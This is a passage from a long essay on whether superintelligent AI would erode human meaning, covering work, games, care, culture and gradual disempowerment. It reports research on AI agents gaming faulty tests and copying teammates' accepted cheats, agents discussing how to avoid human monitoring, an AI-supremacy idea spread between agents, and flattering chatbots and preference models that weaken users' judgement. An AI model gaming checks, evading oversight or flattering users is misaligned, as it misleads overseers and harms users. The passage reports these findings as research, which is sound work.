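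A scientist could still try to find a drug without a machine's help, as a climber tries to reach the summit without a helicopter. The striving gap affects only people who want to give the world something it would otherwise lack, but many scientists chose their career for that reason.

### Would human action still make a difference?

Ankit Mishra (2026), in *Obsolescence without hostility*, applies a similar argument to whole societies. In the past, scarcity forced people to take part in producing what they needed, which gave them roles, and through those roles, recognition and purpose. If AI becomes better than people at production, coordination, government and creative problem-solving, and no longer needs their involvement, what people do stops affecting how things turn out. This can happen without anyone forcing people out, as each organisation picks whatever works best. The choices converge,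 and the differences between people that used to give them distinct roles no longer matter, an end point Mishra calls "extinction by success".

The paper also rejects the existentialist reply that people can create their own meaning. It holds that meaning requires an open outcome that people can affect. A follower of Harry Frankfurt would deny this requirement. The climber on Everest is also a partial counterexample, since the outcome of her climb is open and depends on her.

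The argument also tends to conflate bringing about a good result with being indispensable to it. Suppose a woman pulls a drowning child out of a lake while a stronger swimmer stands on the shore, ready to go in if she fails. She saves the child, even though the child would have survived without her. So machines that could do everything better wouldn't automatically stop people from doing things that matter, only from being indispensable. Most people aren't indispensable now, as when a hospital loses a good nurse and usually finds another.

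The lake example also shows the limits of this reply. If the other swimmer is much faster and the woman insists on going first, she puts the child at risk for the sake of being the rescuer. A surgeon who operates when a machine would be safer puts her patient at risk in much the same way. People could keep acting where the stakes are low or where they are nearly as good as the machines, but they would find it hardest to justify keeping the most important work.

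Lederman accepts that meeting other people's needs is good in itself, and that a world where nobody needed help would lack something valuable. But he thinks it would be wrong to regret this too much, and asks what could be more narcissistic than lamenting the end of suffering because it "deprives you of the chance to be a hero". He also thinks that philosophers who praise work forget how bad most of it is. In 2021 Luo Huazhang, a former factory worker in Sichuan, wrote a post called "Lying Flat is Justice" about living as he pleased, and it became hugely popular with overworked young Chinese people.

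This is a strong argument against keeping diseases going to give doctors a purpose, but hardly anyone proposes that. The loss could still be serious. A parent, for example, can be delighted that a child has grown up and still miss being needed.

### Science and art

O'Brien (2025), in *All Play and No Work?*, argues that automating research and art is a more serious threat than automating medicine, because people value the activity as well as the result. When a machine takes over a dull but useful job, people can turn to things worth doing in themselves. If machines then do those things more efficiently too, human research and art might become pointless, a condition O'Brien calls "existential unemployment". People would have fewer incentives to do such work, which could lead to "a great deskilling of humanity". Even if they carried on, O'Brien argues, the mere existence of the machines would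 make their work less meaningful and valuable.

O'Brien concludes that there is some reason to slow AI down. But Cordasco and Véliz (2025), in *Self-Esteem and Technological Unemployment*, argue that shielding people from the technology would not protect their self-esteem or the meaning they get from work. They may be right, because a radiologist who knew she had her job only because the law banned a more accurate machine would find it hard to be proud of her diagnoses.

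Suqing Wu and colleagues (2025) tested whether using AI makes people less keen to work without it. In four online experiments, 3,562 participants did tasks such as writing a Facebook post, an email or a performance review. Some had help from generative AI on the first task, and then everyone did a different task alone. The help improved the first piece of work but not the second. When people who had used AI moved on to working alone, their reported intrinsic motivation (how much they enjoyed the work for its own sake) fell by 11% on average, and their boredom rose by 20%. Both stayed about the same for people who worked alone throughout.

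These effects are modest, and the participants rated their feelings within minutes of finishing a short task that meant little to them. A dull second task may simply have felt duller after an easy first one. The experiments can't show whether a novelist would lose interest in writing after ten years of working with AI.

The evidence on skill is a little better. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey who were practising mathematics. An ordinary chatbot raised one group's practice scores by 48%, but in a later exam without it, that group scored 17% lower than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints and held back the answers raised another group's practice scores by 127%, and the harm in the exam largely disappeared. AI can therefore weaken people's abilities, but it doesn't have to, and a society that wanted to preserve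 skills could choose tools that teach.

Mathematicians have started to test O'Brien's stronger claim, that the mere existence of better machines devalues human work. Lederman wrote in 2025 that Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, expected AI to be a working mathematician's copilot within two years. OpenAI's model had solved hundreds of open problems well before the two years were up. The mathematicians' reactions seem to depend on what they wanted from the subject. Tasmin Chu and Hugo Duminil-Copin had both hoped to find things out. Chu grieved for the years of thinking she had been looking forward to, and Duminil-Copin grieved for his whole field. The medallists who signed the open letter put understanding above solving problems, and a machine's proof, such as that of the Riemann hypothesis, leaves them plenty to understand.

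Scientists whose results have practical uses may have another reason to stay. *Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values*, a 2026 paper, argues in its discussion of job losses that some people must stay employed in research so that humans keep their understanding and control of science. Their work would be necessary, at least until everyone trusted the machines to check themselves. But checking might need only a few experts, and on Danaher and Nyholm's account it would be a smaller achievement than making the discoveries.

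Lederman was raised to see discovery as one of the best things a person could do with their life, and he compares today's researchers to the last polar explorers. When Robert Falcon Scott reached the South Pole in January 1912, he was devastated to find the flag Roald Amundsen had left a month earlier, which meant that nobody else could be first. Lederman now thinks that being first doesn't matter in itself. If we learned that aliens had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, we wouldn't think any less of Fleming's life, because he was the one who saved people here.

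The example doesn't quite fit AI, because the aliens kept their penicillin to themselves, while a superintelligence would presumably share its discoveries. If London's chemists had already been selling penicillin in 1928, Fleming's work on it would have saved nobody. The example shows that being first to discover something is worth little if the discovery has no consequences, and with superintelligence, human discoveries could lose their consequences too.

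Of the things researchers value, understanding looks the least threatened by machines. Akshay Venkatesh, another Fields medallist, seems to suggest, as Lederman reads him, that mathematics could become a subject about human understanding and the special certainty that proof gives. But Lederman's deepest fear is that understanding would not remain a source of meaning either. He says he is not a star in his own field but understands enough of the stars' work to feel part of a shared human effort. Like the computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter, he fears that a superintelligence could be as incomprehensible to people as people are to cockroaches. He might then read about its discoveries without feeling that they had anything to do with him.

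A superintelligence might explain its work very well, just as good teachers already help people understand difficult ideas they could never have thought of themselves. But some of its ideas may be too complicated for any human brain, and people would then have to choose between changing their brains and being left behind.

### Chess, cancer and games

Optimists often point to chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and no human can now compete with a good program on a phone. Yet chess has become more popular. Chess.com, the largest site for playing online, passed 100 million registered members in December 2022. That figure overstates the number of active players, and the pandemic and a hit television drama did much to raise it. Still, computers clearly haven't stopped people from playing chess.

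Superhuman machines may even have made people better players by giving them new ideas to explore. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the players' decisions had changed little for decades, then improved markedly after AlphaGo appeared, partly because players tried more moves that nobody had played before.

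Lee Sedol reacted differently. He had won 18 world championships before AlphaGo beat him 4–1, and when he retired in 2019, he said that even if he became number one, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". He had wanted to be the best at Go, whereas most chess players want to beat the person they are playing. This helps explain why people kept playing after machines surpassed them, and why a few of those who cared most found being surpassed hardest to accept.

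The example of chess generalises badly to activities that people value for their results. A chess player wouldn't want a computer to win her game for her, because that would be cheating. A cancer researcher would be overjoyed if a machine gave her a cure, and something would be wrong with her if she threw it away to go on looking. Difficulty is part of the game in chess but an obstacle in cancer research. Lederman's other examples are like chess in this respect. High jumpers kept jumping after the invention of aircraft, and Greeks ran races although they had horses, but anyone who needed to fetch a doctor would have sent a rider rather than a runner if a horse was available.

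Many activities fall between the two. A mathematician might be thrilled to learn that a conjecture is true but disappointed not to have proved it. A cook wants a good dinner, but she also wants to have made it. Superintelligence would probably disrupt these people's lives less than the cancer researcher's, though it would change their reasons for living that way.

Danaher argues for withdrawing from work into "a more personal world of games". He follows the philosopher Bernard Suits, who defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. Climbing a mountain and learning a piano sonata both fit the definition, so Danaher's virtual world could involve computers but needn't. It is virtual because little depends on what people do there and everyone knows it. People could still develop skill, courage, generosity and a sense of fair play.

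In a 2016 talk on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions, Danaher cited research suggesting that young American men were working less, playing more video games and feeling happier. The percentage of people in their 20s and early 30s who said they were happy rose from the low 80s to the high 80s over about 15 years. But the games may not have caused the increase, and happiness isn't the same as meaning. These young men could also go back to a world where work mattered.

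Knell and Rüther doubt that games can supply enough meaning. They imagine that the gods let Sisyphus's stone stay at the top after it has rolled down a million times. He now has an achievable goal and a very large unnecessary obstacle, so he is playing a game, but his life hardly seems much more meaningful. The example is a little unfair, because rolling a stone is dull and Sisyphus didn't volunteer. Chess rewards a lifetime of study, and players share it with opponents and fans. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Work, Play, Reality* disputes that achievement is the main value of play. If so, Danaher is wrong to treat games mostly as replacements for lost achievements, but they may still be worth playing.

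Suits had doubts of his own. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), he describes a utopia where people have everything they want and spend their time playing games, some of which look exactly like carpentry or scientific research. At the end of the book, he imagines that some of these people would decide their lives were scarcely worth living if those lives were only games. They would then persuade themselves that people built better houses than computers did, and that scientific problems solved long ago needed solving again. It's only a story, but it shows a real weakness in the idea, because some people can enjoy an activity only while they believe it matters.

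Lederman is more hopeful. He calls such activities "artificial projects", a category that would include polar expeditions, and thinks they could become central to people's lives. He adds one project that he doesn't consider artificial, which is making oneself into a particular person, with one's own humour, patience and tastes. A machine could change someone's character on request, but it couldn't decide for her who she wanted to be without taking the project away from her.

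### Love and care

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay about what could go right with AI, Amodei writes that meaning comes mostly from human relationships and connection, not from economic labour. He enjoys swimming, video games and talking to friends, and thinks people could spend years on very difficult projects even if an AI could do them better.

He also remarks that hunter-gatherers might have thought life without hunting would be meaningless. Some did think so, and Plenty Coups said that nothing happened after the buffalo went away. Their descendants found other ways to live, but many of these were jobs that other people needed done, such as farming, teaching and law. The comparison is therefore reassuring about a change from one kind of useful work to another, but less reassuring about a world where no useful work remains.

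Amodei's argument is stronger for relationships, which don't depend on being better than anyone. People rarely love their friends for being the best available, and a man grieving for his wife is not consoled by knowing that other women are wittier. If relationships are the main source of meaning, superintelligence could leave most of it intact.

People show love partly by being useful. They cook for each other, sit up with sick children, lend money and give advice. Bostrom's example of the machine nanny is uncomfortable because it can make a parent's care look selfish. If a father sometimes snaps at his child and the machine never would, he seems to put his own wish to be needed before the child's good when he looks after the child himself. Friends might face a milder version of this problem if everyone had a wiser adviser to call on.

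Lederman disputes this for small things. A parent who changes a nappy clumsily does no lasting damage, and the value of people looking after one another could easily outweigh a small loss of quality. This seems right for nappies and bedtime stories, but it wouldn't justify a parent treating meningitis at home. Even on Lederman's view, the case for meeting a need oneself weakens as the need becomes more serious.

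Knell and Rüther think that people will remain necessary in care and teaching because machines lack consciousness and real empathy. They suggest that governments use the wealth from automation to expand these professions and offer everyone a part-time job in them. Good care may not always require feeling, though a lonely patient might well want company from someone who feels something. Knell and Rüther acknowledge that they assume AI won't become conscious. They also accept that the need for care is finite, and that people with no talent for it might have less meaningful lives than others.

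The father in Bostrom's example has one advantage that doesn't depend on any theory of machine consciousness. If his daughter wants him in particular to read to her, no other reader will do, even one with a better voice. But he is needed only as long as she keeps wanting this, and she may stop, since she will have grown up with a machine nanny that never loses its temper.

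## How could culture and institutions stop serving people?

Most purposes that might survive deep redundancy depend partly on culture. Whether the daughter keeps wanting her father to read to her depends on him, but also on what other families do and what people around her consider a good childhood. The grandmother who wants a scarf from her granddaughter may have grown up among people who thought that making a present showed more love than buying one. If the culture changed, people could lose even the purposes that machines can't take over, and they might not mind. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that AI could turn culture, the economy and the state away from people's interests even if no machine tried to seize power.

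### Why societies serve people at all

Economies, states and cultures give people much of what they want, though far from perfectly or equally. Kulveit and colleagues see two reasons for this. People deliberately steer these systems by voting, striking, boycotting companies and arguing about what is right. The systems have also always needed people to function. A factory needs workers healthy enough to turn up, an army needs soldiers willing to obey, and a song needs singers. Kulveit and colleagues think this need may matter more than deliberate steering but is hard to appreciate because nobody has seen a society without it. If AI replaces human labour and thought, the need disappears. Deliberate steering also weakens, since a strike achieves little if the employer doesn't need the strikers.

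In the American economy, people mostly make things for other people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and labour's share of output has stayed at around 60% for over a century. A nurse can buy coffee because growers, shippers and baristas want her money, and she has money because a hospital wants her work. If machines did all the work, people would lose their wages and, by default, most would also lose their say in what the economy produces. Managers would find it hard to keep people in charge of decisions if rival firms made faster and better decisions without human involvement.

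States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which has given rulers reasons to educate their citizens and extend their rights. Even a dictator depends on police officers who might refuse an order. Governments funded by oil can listen less to their citizens, and a government that was funded by taxes on AI companies and used machines as police might listen less still. Elections could continue while politicians asked AI systems which laws to pass and how to write and interpret them. Norway is one exception to the oil pattern. It was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so a state that no longer needs its citizens' taxes won't necessarily neglect them.

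Kulveit and colleagues warn that using one of these systems to repair another can just move the problem. If the government pays everyone an income to replace their wages, people come to depend on a government that no longer depends on them. One system can also influence another in harmful ways. For decades, tobacco companies used their money to shape both the law and people's attitudes to smoking.

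### What used to limit harmful customs

Kulveit and colleagues describe culture in evolutionary terms. A cultural variant is an idea, practice or belief that can be copied and can spread or die out. Bedtime stories, for example, spread because children enjoy them and parents remember them fondly, and they may also help children learn to read. Other variants spread by exploiting people's weaknesses or by force, as a parasite spreads at its host's expense.

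Until now, every cultural practice has needed people to carry it on. This helped useful practices, because communities that knew how to store grain or settle feuds tended to do well, and so did their customs. It also limited how much harm a practice could do, because a custom that ruined its followers usually disappeared with them. The Shakers, a Christian sect that gave up sex, had several thousand members in the United States in the mid-19th century. They recruited converts and adopted orphans but had no children of their own, and the sect has almost died out.

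Customs have always needed human hosts, but this has only loosely limited how harmful they can be. Foot-binding crippled Chinese girls for centuries without destroying the communities that practised it, partly because it improved a girl's chances of a good marriage. The need for hosts protected communities from ruin more than it protected individuals from misery, and it didn't guarantee that anyone's life was meaningful. But if customs no longer needed hosts, ones that left whole communities with no reason to work, marry or bring up children might last longer than they could have in the past.

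### How AI could change what spreads

The printing press and the camera changed how people copied culture, but people still had to write the books, read them and recommend them. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) divides cultural change into the creation, transmission and selection of variants, and predicts that AI will affect all three. A machine could write a bedtime story, read it to a child, and choose the next one based on which stories had held other children's attention. Parents would no longer need to know any stories themselves, though they might approve of every one the machine told.

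As machines took over these steps, selection would begin to favour whatever machines could easily understand and pass on, or whatever benefited them. Kulveit and colleagues give an early example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a character that called itself Sydney and was moody, defensive about its identity and at times hostile. Users posted the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text ended up in the data that companies used to train later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models, including Meta's Llama 3.1.

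The example shows that a pattern can survive because machines reproduce it easily, but not that machines can keep a pattern going against people's wishes. Sydney became famous because people found it fascinating, and the companies that objected to it suppressed it in most of their products. Kulveit and colleagues accept that Sydney did little harm.

AI could also speed up cultural change. Companies already test different headlines and designs on users to see which hold their attention, and AI could search far more widely for ideas that exploit people's biases. Societies usually develop what Kulveit and colleagues call cultural "antibodies", such as the habit of distrusting emails from strangers who offer a fortune. That habit took years to learn, and people might never catch up if machines produced a new kind of trickery every week. Even content that people like could be harmful if it changed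 faster than they could learn its effects.

People could resist by avoiding AI, but that may become difficult. Machines offer patience, affection and teaching that many people can't get from anyone else, and at a low price. Once most conversation and entertainment passes through AI, someone who refuses to use it could struggle to take part, much as people now struggle to go to court without a lawyer.

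*Memetic Capture* (2026) goes further than Kulveit and colleagues and argues that the whole process starts in culture, because that is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. It cites social media as a precedent, claiming that recommendation algorithms have already radicalised politics, shifted elections and eroded trust in institutions. The evidence for this is disputed. Around the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave thousands of Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the usual algorithmic one. Over three months, these users spent less time on the platforms, but their polarisation didn't change significantly. The experiment couldn't show what a decade of algorithms had done to society as a whole.

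### A small calculation

A simple model shows how machines could keep alive a custom that people would otherwise drop. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose some people start to give their friends public scores out of ten. Most of them dislike it, and if only people passed the custom on, it would shrink by 10% a year. But AI assistants find the scores easy to read and useful for planning parties, so they keep suggesting them, and if only machines passed the custom on, it would grow by 5% a year. Let *a* be the share of the copying that machines do, *h* the yearly growth rate when people do the copying, and *m* the rate when machines do it. The custom's overall growth rate is then

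growth = (1 − a)h + a·m

With h = −0.10 and m = +0.05, this gives:

| Share of copying by machines (*a*) | Yearly growth of the custom |
|---|---|
| 0% | −10% |
| 50% | −2.5% |
| 67% | 0% |
| 80% | +2% |
| 100% | +5% |

The custom starts to spread once machines do more than two thirds of the copying. The threshold is lower for customs that people dislike less. If a custom would shrink by only 2% a year when copied only by people, machines would need to do just 29% of the copying for it to spread. Mildly unpopular customs would therefore be the first to escape human control, and people might not care enough about any one of them to object.

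The model leaves out a lot. It treats *h* and *m* as fixed, but people who grow up with friend scores may come to like them, which would raise *h*. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* points out that people also choose which machines to use. If they dropped assistants that kept suggesting scores, *m* would fall. The model also doesn't distinguish copying a practice from taking part in it, such as machines sending each other a prayer and people praying.

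Competition between groups is also missing. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) simulated communities that used AI in different ways. Heavy use can crowd out the slow experimenting that produces new ideas. But selection between groups could favour lighter use that let culture keep building on itself, provided the groups had strong boundaries and light use didn't reduce the variety of human ideas much. This result is more reassuring for a world of separate communities than for one where everybody uses the same few assistants.

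The model also leaves out how many followers a custom has at the start. A custom that begins with ten people and grows by 2% a year will still have fewer than a hundred followers after a century. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) reaches a similar result about types of AI in a more formal model. Selection there can take many human generations if the favoured type starts out rare or has only a small advantage. The delay gives people time to act, but it could also mislead them, because in the paper's model, how well AI serves people shortly after they lose control of it may differ considerably from how well selection eventually makes it serve them.

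### Being marginal and being irrelevant

Kulveit and colleagues separate relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever, but their share of influence shrinks. They might live comfortably on dividends or government payments while most of the economy worked on vast calculations that meant nothing to them. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure even basic things. Machines might outbid them for land and energy, so that food became unaffordable while entertainment was almost free.

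Relative disempowerment in culture might resemble the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America today. Modern tools and media have helped Indigenous artists make more elaborate work, reach larger audiences and build ties between tribes. In some ways their cultures are more vibrant than ever, but they have little influence on the countries around them. Human culture could likewise flourish while having little influence on a much larger machine culture.

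The comparison offers some hope, because a culture doesn't need to be dominant to give people meaning. The Field Museum exhibition that a Crow tribal leader likened to counting coup meant a great deal to the people at the ceremony, even though most Americans knew little about it. A people's control over its own affairs may matter more than its share of the wider culture. In British Columbia, First Nations that governed themselves had far fewer youth suicides than those that didn't. Indigenous peoples have won back some of that control by persuading other humans, through courts and public opinion, but people on the margins of a machine culture might have nobody comparable to persuade.

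Absolute disempowerment in culture would be much worse. Machines might produce ideas and works that no human could understand, mostly for one another, or draw people into ideological battles that those people could barely follow. Hatred of humanity has never made a durable ideology because it needed human followers, but machines could sustain it. Only absolute disempowerment clearly resembles a loss-of-meaning catastrophe, since someone who has merely lost influence over the wider culture can still sing in a choir.

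### When a measure replaces what people care about

Institutions can also stop serving people when they rely on measures that only approximate what people want. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person who wants meaningful connection with others on a social network. The recommendation system can't observe connection, so it measures engagement, such as clicks and time spent. The company counts daily active users, and investors look at quarterly revenue. The programmers, managers and investors may all do their jobs well, but the user still ends up scrolling late into the night instead of connecting with others.

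An hour of talking to an old friend and an hour of compulsive scrolling look the same in the figures. This difference is lost at the first step, and nobody further up can recover it. Edelman and colleagues make the same complaint about economists' habit of inferring preferences from choices. If a man puts his career before his family, we can't tell from that choice alone whether he is ambitious or gave in to pressure. They propose "thick models of value", richer representations that would record why people care about something.

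Similarly, politicians want school results they can point to, so test scores become the goal, and parents and voters argue about how to raise them. Many of these people might prefer schools that produced creative and well-rounded adults, but they have no way to say so in a debate about scores. Regulators could correct such mistakes, but they usually take years, and the technology changes faster. AI could make the problem worse by pursuing the measured goal much more effectively than people do.

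In these examples people still want the original thing, so they can complain that they aren't getting it. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a deeper problem, which he calls value capture. Someone with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and starts making decisions by the simplified version. A woman buys a fitness tracker because she wants to feel healthier and ends up caring about her step count. Nguyen also argues that law school applicants used to have to work out what they wanted from a legal education, but once rankings existed, many simply aimed for the highest-ranked school that would take them.

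Value capture makes it hard to tell whether an institution has failed. If people come to want likes instead of friends, a platform that supplies likes gives them what they want. On Frankfurt's view of meaning, the platform may even make their lives more meaningful, provided they care enough about the likes. Wolf would say they have swapped something worthwhile for something that isn't. A customer satisfaction survey couldn't detect the difference, and neither could an AI that learned people's values from their behaviour.

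Some simplification is useful. A hospital that tracks how many of its patients die can save lives that a more sensitive discussion of good care would not, and large organisations could hardly work without shared measures. People also notice capture and escape it, as when someone stops wearing a fitness tracker because it has spoiled her walks. The Fields medallists who protested in September had noticed something like it in their own subject, but they had spent decades learning to value understanding. A student who had known only the benchmarks would have less to compare them with.

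### Do ideas already spread among AIs?

Machines can become hosts for culture only if they pick up ideas and habits from one another. Researchers have had a chance to watch for this on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents (programs that can act on their own) that opened in January 2026. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) reports that the site had more than 1.5 million members within weeks. According to Gray, the agents discussed how to avoid human monitoring and founded a religion called Crustafarianism, though some people suspected human interference. It is hard to know how much of the activity there was the agents' own doing.

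Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, found little culture on the site. The average topic of the posts soon stabilized, but individual posts remained very different from one another. Agents replied to one another constantly without becoming more alike. No lasting leaders emerged, and when agents mentioned influential members, they often made them up. Li and colleagues conclude that having many agents talk to one another is not enough to make a society.

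*MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 of the agents for a month, found that they did respond to feedback. Agents posted more after other agents had voted for their posts, and then drifted away from the characters they had been given. They adopted the customs of particular communities and objected when others broke them. Hostile posts early in a discussion led to more conflict later, although agents usually withdrew from a quarrel instead of escalating it. The two studies may disagree because they measured different things, since members of a community can share manners while still talking about different subjects. Many agents also ran on similar models, so some of what looks like shared custom could come from shared training.

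Experiments give clearer answers because researchers control what the agents see. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tried to develop ideas that agents would pass on. They put six agents to work on a software project and gave one a cause to promote, such as protecting whales or the supremacy of AI over humans. Another model rewrote the instructions over many rounds and kept the versions that spread best. In one run, the other agents adopted the whale cause, started a "cetacean acoustic preservation project" and recorded it in their memory files.

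Harmless causes spread more easily than harmful ones. The supremacy message took hold in three of the models tested, including Google's Gemini 3 Flash, but three others, including GPT-5.4, resisted it. A short warning about such ideas in an agent's instructions made the agent almost immune. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the danger "real but currently limited". They also had to design the ideas themselves, so the experiment shows that machines can pick up and spread such ideas, but not how often ideas would evolve to exploit machines without human design.

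*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) comes closer to showing selection at work. It reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems, but one of the tests for each problem was wrong, so correct code would fail it. They were told not to write code just to satisfy the test, and to report the fault if they couldn't do the task properly. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could see one another's earlier work, and an automatic check marked code as accepted if it passed the tests. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat by a teammate, 94% cheated as well, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

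Rejecting the cheats helped less than one might expect. When an AI reviewer read the code and rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat still cheated. Vaid also planted a single cheater in networks of 256 agents and left the work unlabelled, so none of it had been approved. On the first problem, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. With warnings from honest agents, it reached only 12%.

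People had explicitly forbidden this cheating, yet it spread because machines copied it and an automatic check rewarded it. That is very close to what Kulveit and colleagues fear, but the cheating didn't last. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In another experiment, agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more than twice as likely to cheat on a new problem within the same conversation (70% against 32%). A culture survives because newcomers learn it, but when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap almost vanished (39% against 32%).

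The models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. This suggests training can make agents resist bad examples, although Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did. All the tasks were programming problems, and nobody has yet shown a custom spreading among machines for years, or from machines to people who don't want it.

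### Would people let it happen?

The fullest critique of the disempowerment argument, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that culture could become more dangerous once societies no longer need productive people. But it doubts that everyone would lose power. If machines did all the work, their human owners would receive the income, and governments could tax any wages that AIs earned. The likely result would be a few extremely powerful people and many powerless ones, which is bad but isn't the disempowerment of humanity. The paper guesses that total disempowerment while AI does what its makers intend is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals.

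Whether a dozen owners control a culture or nobody does matters less for meaning than for power, since most people would have no more say in the first case than in the second. Owners could, however, choose to leave other people's customs alone, which nobody could do if the culture were outside anyone's control.

On culture, the critique argues that people would still control demand even if machines supplied everything. Some people would become addicted to harmful content, but they would visibly do badly and lose status, while others would copy those who were thriving. Defenders of the disempowerment thesis answer that culture largely determines what people want, so whoever supplies it also shapes demand. French aristocrats had far more wealth and power than Voltaire, but they read him, and some came to doubt their own privileges. A sceptic can reply that they read Voltaire because few defenders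 of the aristocracy were as witty. AI could make every side of an argument equally entertaining, and then people might choose the side that was good for them. This seems too hopeful, since many people already spend their evenings on apps they wish they used less.

A more direct objection is that people would have good advice. If engineers learned to make AI honest and loyal, anyone could ask an assistant whether the present course led to disaster, and then change it. The leaders of the most powerful companies and countries would have especially strong reasons to ask. This is probably the best reason to doubt the argument, because each gradual change that Kulveit and colleagues describe would be much easier to stop if a trusted adviser pointed it out early.

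Such advice may not be what people ask for. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found in *Who's in Charge?* that preference models, which developers use to train assistants to give answers people like, sometimes favour answers that weaken users' own judgement. Users may prefer these answers in the short term. The critique imagines a future in which most people choose assistants that flatter them and play down the risks, and dismiss anyone who points this out.

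Being free to ignore an adviser protects people less than it seems to. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) points out that this freedom applies to a single exchange. Over a long relationship, a person may follow more and more of the advice and come to want different things, without either change feeling like a loss. Even a well-meaning adviser could have this effect. For example, a man who asks an assistant every evening how to talk to his wife may eventually have no view of his own about it.

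A warning also doesn't remove the pressure to compete. Suppose two rival firms each have a perfectly loyal AI. One firm tells its AI to win, and the other tells its AI to win while keeping human managers in charge. If the managers slow the second firm down, it loses, even though everyone understood what was happening. Critics respond that the first firm's shareholders still own it and can spend the profits, and that only a few companies and governments would need to agree on limits. They may be right about limits on the most powerful systems, but agreement among a few leaders would be less useful for culture, where the changes would come from billions of people choosing AI stories, tutors and friends.

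*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also questions whether people need to stay in control, since they are often selfish and short-sighted, and good machines might look after them better than they look after themselves. This is a fair objection to the view that only influence matters, as many people in the past have led meaningful lives with very little of it. But if machines protected people's customs only because the machines happened to be good, those customs would be safe only as long as the machines stayed good.

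Jedlička (2026) thinks people would fight back. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, he criticises Kulveit and colleagues, and Kasirzadeh's account of accumulating risks, for describing a society that slides into catastrophe without serious opposition. In both accounts, he says, every feedback loop makes things worse. But people respond to what they think is happening, as when customers who wrongly believe a bank is failing withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Fear of AI could likewise produce movements, bans and conflicts long before AI could do what people feared. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a social singularity, and thinks the most serious disruptions may come from these reactions as well as from AI itself.

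This is a good criticism of any forecast of steady decline, but it doesn't establish which side would win. Kulveit and colleagues expect resistance, but they think people who limit their use of AI will eventually lose out to people who don't. The Amish are a test of that claim. They have turned down much of modern technology for over a century, and there are now about 400,000 of them in North America, roughly twice as many as 20 years ago. They have very little influence over the countries they live in, and hardly anyone would say their lives lack meaning. But they also depend on courts and police to protect their farms, and on the government's continued willingness to provide that protection.

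## Can machine-made words and art weaken the meaning of human ones?

The Amish know who is preaching to them and who wrote their letters, but most other people now see words and pictures on screens, where it is often hard to tell whether a person made them. Two writers have called the possible result a "semantic apocalypse", but they mean different things. The Canadian novelist R. Scott Bakker thinks people will lose their ability to understand and judge one another. The American neuroscientist Erik Hoel thinks art and language will stop moving people.

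Both are writing about what a word, a smile or a painting conveys, which isn't the same as meaning in life. But the two are connected, since a wedding vow or a lullaby matters to people partly because of what it conveys and who it comes from.

### Bakker's argument

Bakker coined the phrase "semantic apocalypse" for his 2008 novel *Neuropath*. At first he mostly had brain science in mind, as in his lecture that year, which Srnicek responded to in *The Semantic Apocalypse* (2008). AI had become central by the time of Bakker's *Enlightenment How?* (2018).

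He starts from the fact that nobody can see what is going on in someone else's brain, which is too complicated to work out anyway. People rely instead on mental shortcuts that respond to small cues, such as a tone of voice or a raised eyebrow. It takes very little to trigger them. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel made a short film in which a few geometric shapes move around a box, and nearly everyone who watches it sees characters in a drama.

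Shortcuts work only in the right surroundings. A frog can catch flies by snapping at small dark dots because the dots around a pond are usually flies. It would go hungry in a place where the dots were something else. Similarly, for nearly all of human history, anything that spoke kindly was a person, who had a reputation to protect and might need a favour one day. People could lie, but they usually had to go on living near those they had lied to.

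Artificial speakers give the same cues as people, but with no person behind them. In an essay he wrote around 2017 and posted in 2025, Bakker describes experiments with a game called Cyberball. Volunteers in a brain scanner play catch on a screen with a simple program that they think is two other people, and they feel real distress when it stops throwing them the ball. Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs, used more than 70,000 bots to keep its customers hopeful. Bakker compares such programs to invasive species. In an interview with Krašovec and Bauer, *Scarlett Johansson leaps to your lips*, he imagines a world with a hundred thousand chatbots for every person.

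In the last step of the argument, moral and social judgement stops solving the problems it used to solve. Suppose a man has quarrelled with his brother. A friend who knows them both might tell him to apologise, and he would have to listen if he wanted to keep the friend. A chatbot that has never met the brother can agree with the man. He feels that someone has heard his case and taken his side, but that feeling is no longer evidence of whether he was right.

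Two recent studies offer some evidence for this step. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) had people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those whose chatbot flattered them became surer that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship, and they rated its answers as better. The researchers measured intentions soon after the conversation, so it isn't clear how many friendships would suffer.

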